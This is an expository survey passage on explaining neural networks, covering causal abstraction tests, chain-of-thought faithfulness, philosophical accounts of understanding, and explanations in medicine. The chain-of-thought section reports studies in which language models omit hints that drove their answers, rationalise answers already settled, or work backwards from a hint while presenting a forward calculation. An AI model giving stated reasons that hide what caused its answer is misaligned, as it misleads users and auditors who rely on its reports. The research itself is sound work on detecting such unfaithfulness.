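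Researchers who look only for linear translations may miss information that a network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that memorise sequences of symbols by using a vector's direction to record the symbol and its size to record the position, so no linear translation separates the two. They know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, although some concepts in these models need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues mention evidence that models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

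Restricting translations also means assuming something about how the network stores variables, which the experiment might have been meant to test. If researchers look only for linear representations, a failure to match could mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it stores the variables non-linearly. A match isn't conclusive either. Méloux and colleagues found their competing explanations without any rotation, and Sutter and colleagues' linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Makelov and colleagues showed that a linear patch can also work by activating a normally idle path.

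### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

The translation in the proof memorises what to do with every mixture of inputs, so a natural remedy is to test it on inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues had always tested on new sentences, but the names in them could have appeared in training. When they tested only on names that hadn't, even the powerful translations no longer matched the untrained Pythia model. For the trained model, the powerful translations still matched perfectly and linear ones did fairly well. This is the best evidence that the experiments can distinguish a network that has learned something from one that hasn't.

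Geiger and colleagues argue more broadly for this requirement. They accept unrestricted translation as a minimal definition of carrying out a computation, because we can use it to control the network's output. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, since we usually want to know what a system will do in situations we haven't observed. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces using the two tests, we can expect the child to cope with pairs of arrows too. The translation must then also work for arrows, which is unlikely if it has little to do with how the child thinks. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task, such as a price in a different currency.

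This requirement makes the result depend on which new inputs researchers choose. A network might use an algorithm for familiar names and something else for rare ones, and a single score would not reveal the difference. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, divide the inputs into regions where a proposed explanation works and regions where it fails, then look for what distinguishes them. New inputs of the same kind may also fail to separate rival algorithms. In the experiment with three pairs, the powerful translations matched both algorithms on new test inputs.

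### Requiring internal states to represent something

Another way to exclude artificial translations is to require that the parts of the network they pick out represent something. Geiger and colleagues list three criteria for a part to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

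In the example with two pairs, h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the last two inputs are the same. Their values depend on whether those inputs match, and the output depends on their values. They can also be wrong. When we patched them, they indicated "different" although the last two inputs were both 0, and the network gave the wrong answer for its actual input.

The criteria exclude less than one might hope. Geiger and colleagues think that any part of a network meets the first two if it plays the right causal role under a translation, even a complicated one. The third has a different problem. Suppose a trained network wrongly treats one particular pair as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair. But we could write a slightly different simple model that also treats the pair as the same, and it would match the network perfectly. The amended model is better on the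 causal condition alone, and under that model the network has made no mistake.

We can say that a network made a mistake only if we have a reason to prefer the less accurate model. That model may be simpler, or the larger system may correct the network's answer. Woodward's account of explanation doesn't provide such reasons, so anyone who uses representation to rule out artificial translations also needs a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

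### Checking the measures on known systems

Nobody knows the correct simple description of a large trained network, so it is hard to tell whether a measure of causal abstraction works. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. These systems include colliding particles, explained by a gas law, and the transistors of a 1970s processor, explained by the instructions they carry out. The researchers also made incorrect explanations for each system and checked whether the measures detected the errors.

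Measures based on intervention did best overall. The researchers then designed six harder cases, in which the error had no visible effect on ordinary runs or appeared only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six, and a new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all of them. It makes random interventions and averages the difference between the two sides of the abstraction condition. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if they are as irrelevant as the explanation implies. Without this step, the measure missed two of the six errors.

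The extra step can be too strict. The k values in the network with two pairs have no counterpart in the simple model, but disturbing them would change the answer because they carry the results of the tests to the output. Unless a researcher first assigned them to one of the simple model's variables, the measure would penalise a correct explanation.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the incorrect explanations. Rare errors take more tests to find, whatever the size of the network. If an explanation is wrong for one input in a hundred, a researcher needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the error.

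Only one of the ten systems was a neural network, and its makers had compiled it from a known program instead of training it. The new measure also takes the translation as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough translation could still pass, so the measure doesn't solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks perform a task in the same way, without having to propose an algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the task, then measure how well a linear map turns the internal values of one network or variant into those of another. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, they treat the two networks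 as sharing an explanation. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1.

They first tried this on networks they built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Two networks with the same algorithm scored high even when their architectures differed. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

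Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use the same circuit for the name-picking task and that Pythia models use a different one. Sun and Toneva's scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one that works in the same way. But they would first need to know which components of the large model don't contribute to the task, and finding that out is much of the work they hoped to avoid. The comparison also relies on linear translations, so it could miss similarities between networks that store the same information in different non-linear forms.

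## The reasons a language model states for its answer

Finding the algorithm inside a network takes a lot of work. Language models seem to offer a shortcut, because anyone can ask one why it gave an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length.

Researchers often treat a model's stated reasons as explanations of its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mention chains of thought. By the classifier's count, 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the chain of thought misdescribed a model's computation. It counted 14 such papers among the 35 on medical AI.

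A model produces its stated reasons word by word, like any other output, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe what led to the answer. So we can ask whether they name what caused the answer, as we do with any explanation method.

### Causing an answer and reporting its cause

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to lend to an applicant whose file contains a manager's note: "I would turn this one down." The model writes that the applicant's savings have fallen for two years, then recommends refusing the loan. The sentence about savings may have caused that recommendation, because the model generates each word from all the text before it, including text it has written.

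But without the note, the model might not have picked out her savings. In that case, the text caused the refusal but left out the note that led to it. A text can also report the cause of an answer correctly without having influenced the answer. Suppose the model recommends a refusal straight away, the clerk asks why, and it replies, "Because your manager advised it." If the model would have recommended approval without the note, the reply is correct, but it came too late to cause the refusal. Finally, the note may lead to a refusal whatever the model writes about savings, in which case the sentence about savings is only a plausible account.

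Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful text. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is doubtful because a model can reason badly, as they acknowledge, and an auditor would want a text that accurately reports a bad reason, such as the applicant's race.

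### Adding a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons leave out a cause of its answer by introducing a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer switches to that option, they check whether the stated reasons mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B for a new question and justified it at length without mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

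In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by adding a hint to the prompt that stated an answer. The models usually gave that answer, even on questions where they would often have answered differently without the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint's influence about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

The result also depends on which text researchers examine. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of 12 open-weight reasoning models, searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

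A model's mention of a hint doesn't prove that the hint affected its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 cited one kind of hint in 59% of the answers it had switched, but only 63% of the answers that cited the hint had switched. For another kind of hint, 11% of the answers that cited it had switched.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They gave the models information about someone's preferences, such as whether the person was liberal or conservative, rather than suggesting an answer. In one case, the model was then asked about a county vote on resettling refugees. The information came from the user's message or a software tool, and it either stated the preference in a plain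 summary or implied it through raw material such as emails.

A text can mention a preference without saying that it affected the answer, so Gema and colleagues counted only texts that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when the preference was only implied. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The researchers also instructed the models to name each source and state how it shaped the answer, which narrowed the gap in unreported tailoring for seven models but widened it for four.

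The hint test covers only the cause that researchers plant, so a text can mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else. Researchers can check a stated reason by changing the factor it cites. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that builds a new prompt from the factors the reasoning called decisive and checks whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. For the loan applicant, we could edit the file to show that her savings had risen and see whether the model still recommends a refusal.

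### Editing the written reasoning

Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the error to 6% and chose the nearest wrong option, 4.67%.

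"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" reports an experiment that cut a model's reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer. On algebra problems, the model's answer after its full reasoning differed from its answer without any reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time, so the model mostly wrote reasons for an answer it would have given anyway.

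Two further edits tested whether the benefit of reasoning came from something other than its content. Replacing the text with rows of dots let the model do as much computation but didn't improve its accuracy. Paraphrasing the text barely reduced accuracy, so its exact wording probably didn't contain hidden information that helped the model.

A model may use the text and still give the same answer after an edit. It may correct the error, or it may have several routes to the answer, like the backup heads that take over when researchers disable GPT-2's name movers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 when someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its working for the square root of 144. An edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may partly reflect its response to unfamiliar text. Even if the answer depends on the text, the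 test doesn't show why the model wrote that text. In the loan example, deleting the sentence about savings might reverse the refusal without revealing anything about the manager's note.

### Easy and hard questions

If a model can answer a question without working through it, its written reasoning has little effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than a model with 175 billion did. On addition problems, answers depended less on the written reasoning when the model was larger or the problem was easier. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

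Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by corrupting one step of the reasoning in correct answers, deleting everything after that step and letting the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
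| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers changed numbers in the mathematics and inserted false statements elsewhere. So they also changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, and the share of wrong answers rose to 64.5%. False statements had led to wrong answers in less than a quarter of cases on those same problems. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error, but the type seems to matter a good deal too. Models are also more likely to fail hard questions for reasons unrelated to the planted error, although the wrong answers tended to reuse words from it.

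A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was much less likely to carry errors through to the answer, which Jia and Mu attribute to its training in reasoning. A model can therefore have a low rate of wrong answers either because it ignores its reasoning or because it checks that reasoning.

Together, these experiments suggest that a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning when the question is hard. But they test only whether the reasoning affects the answer, and it can do that while omitting a hint that also influenced the answer.

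### Whether an omitted hint makes an explanation false

An explanation can correctly name some causes and omit others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses this incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A network carries out many computations at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out.

They repeated the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the texts failed it. Then they replaced the failed texts with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Many of the texts had therefore contributed to the answer even though they omitted the hint.

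They also generated many texts for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares beside the right options, generating more texts made little difference. These results are a weak defence of written reasoning, because a user normally reads only one text and would miss a mention in another.

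Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and cₕ the reasoning it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect of a hint is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when we add the hint but keep the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change when we leave out the hint but use the reasoning it led to. If the probability is normally 10%, and rises to 30% with only the hint added and to 50% with only the new reasoning, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40.

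With the professor's opinion as the hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on every set of questions, even though the texts did not mention the professor. The language model they used to detect mentions found only 31% of the real ones, and only 36% of those it reported were real. But their conclusions held when they repeated the earlier tests using only texts with none of the hint's words.

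So these texts don't merely justify an answer already settled, but the result doesn't show that they report the causes of the answer. A text that argues for the professor's choice without mentioning the professor can cause the answer and still mislead a reader about where the argument came from. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal, consistent with this result, to treat written reasoning as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message to a reader.

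Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student learning how to solve a problem may be satisfied with a sound argument, whatever prompted it. The loan applicant needs to know about the manager's note if she wants to contest the refusal.

*CASE* (2026) proposes a stricter standard: a text is faithful only if the input affects the answer entirely through the text, with no direct effect. But a text that just said "refuse" could meet this standard without giving any reason, and *CASE* warns that training a model to meet it may produce such texts.

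### Comparing stated reasons with internal evidence

Hint and editing tests treat the model as a black box. Lanham and colleagues call this a key limitation of their work, because they had no separate way to find out how the model actually reasoned. Other researchers have examined models' internal workings.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the model combined components that calculate sums with others that work like a lookup table, for example by responding to "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class this as an omission, but if no component carried a digit, the description was false.

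In another case, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would give 4. An editing test could easily have missed this, because changing the 0.8 might well have changed the answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning texts with activations on a larger scale, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the reasoning. They also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the text so far had settled on an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probes and the interrupted model often gave the final answer from the start,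 long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the text and the probes advanced, with 0 meaning that the rates were equal. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The gap between the two sets of questions was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227. A probe can read information that a model doesn't use, but the interrupted answers show that the models could already act on it. Some of the apparent deliberation was real, since passages in which a model backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions also shifted a lot.

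The internal evidence is harder to interpret when a model explains an answer it has already given. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) added to each question a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, this raised how often they chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

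There are two possible reasons why the explanation doesn't mention the expert's opinion. The model may not use the opinion when it produces the explanation, and may construct a justification from the answer alone. Or the opinion may influence the explanation without appearing in it. The text is the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of the opinion in the models' activations while they produced the explanation.

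In one model, a direction in the activations predicted very accurately which option the expert had named, and altering the activations along it changed what the model was likely to write next. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the records of which option the expert had named and repeated the procedure. The resulting direction carried no information about the expert's choice, yet altering the activations along it produced an effect 61% to 76% as large. Most of the original effect could therefore have come from disturbing the model, regardless of what the direction represented, so it does not prove that the expert's opinion influenced the explanation.

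Only the fourth model passed such a control, and on only one measure, but in that case the real and scrambled interventions had changed the activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments do not show whether the explanations used the expert's opinion.

Some researchers have instead trained models to describe their own activations, and found that a model explains its own internal states better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture and is therefore not evidence that the model can introspect. A model already computes with its own representations, whereas another model first needs a way to translate them.

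## Whether understanding a model requires knowing causes

A language model's stated reasons can satisfy a reader and still leave out what led to the answer. Whether she then understands the answer depends on what understanding requires. Baron argues that it requires knowing causes:

1. A person understands why something happened only if she has a true belief about what caused it.
2. Researchers design explanation methods to help people understand why a model gave an output.
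3. The methods must therefore give people genuine information about what caused the output.

Information is "genuine" if it correctly identifies causes and spurious if it only appears to. Baron takes philosophers to agree that understanding requires genuine information about causes. They disagree mainly about what else it requires, such as a story linking the cause to the effect.

The first premise is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation, because some explanations involve no causes. For example, arithmetic explains why a lender can't satisfy three fairness demands at once. The premise is more plausible if it covers only explanations of a single output. Anyone who thinks that models contain no causes, as Buijsman now does, can restate it in terms of what the output depended on rather than what caused it.

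The step to the conclusion is less secure. A person might reach a true belief about a cause with the help of a partly false description. If so, a method could help her understand an output without describing the model accurately.

### Feeling that one understands

Baron considers the objection that a method has done its job if people find its explanations satisfying. He replies that an explanation may satisfy people because it is familiar or offers a clear plan of action. Understanding an output, he argues, requires true beliefs about its causes and the ability to draw correct conclusions about similar cases.

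Psychologists have found that people's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how well they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips and helicopters. The ratings started high, fell after people tried to explain each device step by step, and fell again after a test question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues found the same overconfidence among users of a system that predicted whether borrowers would default. Trying to write an explanation may correct overconfidence less when the subject is AI. In another study, it did less to correct people's confidence about how an AI system recognises skin cancer than about how a doctor does.

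Greta Warren and colleagues reported in 2023 on a system that predicted whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Some people read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less. Others read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank a lot. People liked the counterfactual explanations more and trusted the system more after reading them, but both kinds improved their predictions of the system's outputs equally. Judged by satisfaction alone, the counterfactual explanations would have seemed better, although they produced no better understanding than the causal ones.

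Some philosophers therefore define understanding as a set of abilities, as Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. Páez, who wants to replace the word "explainable" with "understandable", includes the abilities to answer what-if questions, to repair or improve a system, and to game it.

Whether someone appears to understand a model depends on which ability researchers test. Someone who wrongly believes that the bank's model decides by postcode will still predict most of its decisions, but she will go wrong when a clerk edits the postcode field. To find out whether she knows what the output depends on, researchers have to ask her what would happen if an input were changed.

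### Useful falsehoods

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so we could use the explanation instead.

This is a fair point about explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's formula or a decision tree fitted to the model's outputs. But many explanations don't imitate the model, and these can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "The model ignores postcode" is true of the bank's model, although nobody could use it to decide on a loan.

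Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends even explanations that only imitate a model. In his account, critics argue that these explanations probably provide no significant understanding because they compute a different function from the model and sometimes give different outputs. He accepts both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because successful scientific models have them too.

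The ideal gas law, for example, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its molecules as taking up almost no space and never attracting one another. No real molecules are like that, but the law is accurate enough in many conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better. Biologists use a model to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. In the model, bats that return favours do better in the long run. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would hide the benefit of returning favours.

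Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and Fleisher thinks LIME's are useful for similar reasons. A sum of a few features is simple enough to read. A score of zero means that a feature makes no important difference, even if the model gives it slight weight. LIME also focuses on small changes to the input, which are usually the ones a person could make. In one case, developers could learn from LIME that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, even though LIME's formula works nothing like the classifier.

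The comparison with physics is weakest for features given a score of zero. A physicist knows that molecules do attract one another, and roughly when the gas law fails. Fleisher himself says a false value is a useful signal because any competent user recognises it as false. But a loan applicant who sees a zero beside "savings" can't tell whether her savings are irrelevant, would matter if they changed a lot, or matter in a way that a simple sum can't express.

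Fleisher also concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered, so many current explanations may be poorly supported. He regards this as a problem for further research, not a reason to abandon such methods. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise answers Rudin by pointing out that scientists have never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and she aims to distinguish idealisations from deceptive "explanations".

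Fleisher's defence still relies on causes. On his account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and can use that information. He also holds that if a bank blames its decision on an applicant's low income, it must be right that income drove the decision. He allows an explanation to be false about how the model computes its output, but not about what the output depended on.

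Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and rejects the truth condition. He argues that nobody can give a true causal explanation of an opaque network's output, so researchers should aim for understanding, which can come from descriptions that are only "true enough". A subway map, for example, distorts distances and tunnel positions, but passengers can rely on it because it shows the right lines, stations and connections.

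Páez overlooks developers, who can inspect and alter a network, and his examples support his conclusion less than he thinks. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard had defended the truth condition with the case of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man doesn't understand why his house burned down. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but we would still say that the engineer can understand the collapse.

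Unlike the man who blames vandals, the engineer can still identify the right cause. If Newtonian calculations led her to blame the wrong girder, she would be no better off than he is. The subway map is similar, because it is accurate about the connections passengers need to know. All these cases are compatible with Baron's first premise. They show that a person can reach a true belief about a cause by using a theory or picture that is false in other ways.

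Páez still thinks that approximate models should be as faithful as possible, that it should be clear where they fail, and that their intended users should find them easy to understand. He complains that researchers rarely check how easy they are to understand. None of the many explanation methods covered in a 2018 review came with an experiment on how long people need to understand its results.

### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

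*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to critics who call such explanations "fool's gold". The paper accepts that the explanations only approximate how a model reaches its outputs, but argues that doctors can still benefit from them.

Explanations can give people a functional understanding of a model, which means knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs without knowing how it works inside. In a 2021 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output. Hatherley and colleagues cite this experiment and conclude that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the model. They are right by Woodward's standard, since the doctor can answer what-if questions.

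Páez argues that functional understanding is not enough, because changing a few inputs and watching the results is a weak basis for generalising, and the patterns people find this way may not hold for future patients. This is a good reason to doubt how far a doctor's understanding extends, but it doesn't show that she has none, because each change she tries reveals something the output really depends on.

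Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system highlighted parts of the image than when it gave only its prediction. This shows that the highlighting was useful, but not that the radiologists understood why the model gave its outputs. A highlighted patch might help just by making a doctor look there again. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other studies explanations made performance worse.

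Their last argument is that we shouldn't hold machines to a higher standard than human experts, whose explanations we rely on even though they often misdescribe how they reached a judgement. But tolerating experts' rationalisations doesn't mean we understand their judgements. An example from Hatherley and colleagues supports this reply. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own position. A tight budget may be a good reason to reject it, but his colleagues would be wasting their time if they raised the money. A borrower who works on the wrong feature because of a false explanation wastes effort in the same way.

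### Understanding the world through a model

A scientist may want to use a model to understand something else, such as what causes a disease.

In earlier work, Sullivan argued that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. Suppose a climate program has to calculate factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A scientist can learn from the program without knowing how it calculates them, as long as the answers are correct. Sullivan thinks that much of what we don't know about neural networks is equally harmless. For example, if other evidence supports the patterns a network finds in images of skin cancer, doctors can learn from the network even though they can't follow its calculations.

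Räz and Beisbart replied in 2022 that networks are not like factorials, because a short rule gives the factorial of any number, but nobody has a short rule for the function that a network computes. Nor does anyone fully understand why networks do well on new data, since the same networks can also memorise images with randomly shuffled labels. A network may therefore predict well for the wrong reasons. To rule this out, a scientist has to learn which features the network uses, which is part of understanding the network. Räz and Beisbart conclude that link uncertainty and opacity are not separate problems. They allow that networks can suggest hypotheses and reveal connections, but consider this weaker than understanding why something happens.

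In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman agrees with these criticisms and seeks causal explanations instead from machine-learning models built to discover causes. Even these models make serious mistakes. One method trains networks on many possible causal graphs and chooses the graph whose simulated data look most real. In 100 runs on the same data, it found one true causal arrow 54 times, reversed it 35 times, and included one false arrow 95 times. Buijsman expects causal graphs extracted from ordinary predictive models to be wrong often too, so he recommends them only as a starting point.

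Sullivan (2022) moves somewhat closer to her critics' position in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. She argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, scientists need stronger evidence linking the model to the world and more transparency about the model.

### Why a faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough

Suppose a model predicts a disease reliably and an explanation correctly reports what the model relies on. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that these two facts don't show how the disease works. Tests of reliability compare the model's predictions with what happens, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model, but neither compares the model's workings with those of the disease.

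In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers labeling the left and right sides of the image. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so only someone who knew about X-rays could tell which was relevant to the disease.

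In that case, testing at more hospitals exposed the problem, but it would not have if the misleading feature had accompanied the disease everywhere. If technicians always positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones, a model that detects the position would make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, however many patients researchers added. To tell the models apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient in the position used for healthy ones. They could edit an existing image or look for a ward that positions everybody alike. Either way, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

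Finally, Oh and Jin imagine two models that make perfect predictions for every possible input, but only one works the way the disease does. Equally faithful explanations of the two models therefore give the scientist one true account of the disease and one false one. Both models pass both tests perfectly, so she can't use the tests to decide which account to believe.

Scientists could instead allow only models that fit a known causal structure. But Oh and Jin point out that the knowledge of that structure then comes from the scientists' assumptions, not from the model.

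This argument is convincing, but it rules out only the inference from reliability and faithfulness alone. Explanations can still be useful to science. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists can then compare with existing theory or test by experiment.

### What people conclude about the world

People without scientific training may draw the same faulty inference when they read a counterfactual explanation. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with 93 people, who considered nine factors when advising a friend on how to increase his salary. Some of the factors plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Some are more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse, and others have nothing to do with salary, such as owning an office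 plant.

Tešić and Hahn randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect employees with that factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary.

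People who received the explanations recommended the factors more strongly than either other group did. The explanations did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, compared with hearing only the AI system's prediction. So the explanations seem to have affected beliefs about what causes a higher salary, not just beliefs about what correlates with one. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for an advanced degree or the choice between public and private sector, which people already recommended strongly.

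A second experiment, with 271 people, tested the effect of a warning. Half the people in each group read a note about the difference between correlation and causation. Those who received counterfactual explanations also read that the explanations described correlations the system had found, not what causes higher salaries. The explanations again led to stronger recommendations among people who didn't read the note, but among those who did, recommendations were about as strong as in the group that saw only the prediction.

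The warning may not have removed every misleading effect, because in this second experiment even people who saw only the prediction recommended the factors more strongly than people who had heard nothing about AI. The measure is also indirect, since Tešić and Hahn inferred causal beliefs from advice. They invented both the system and its explanations, so the results don't show how often real explanations mislead people.

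The note's wording also blurs the distinction between the model and the world. If the explanations were true, owning a plant would have changed the prediction. A more accurate warning would be that owning a plant would change the system's prediction of Tom's salary but might not change his salary.

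## Responsibility for a model's output

Someone who understands why a model refused her a loan may still not know whom to blame. "Responsible" has several meanings. A factor, such as a person, an unpaid debt or a damaged chip, is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring the outcome about. A person is morally responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame her for it, and legally liable if the law can make her pay compensation or a penalty.

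A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes someone who turns on a light and, through circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She caused the harm but is not to blame for it. The law can also make someone liable without blame, for example by making a car's registered keeper pay for any damage the car does.

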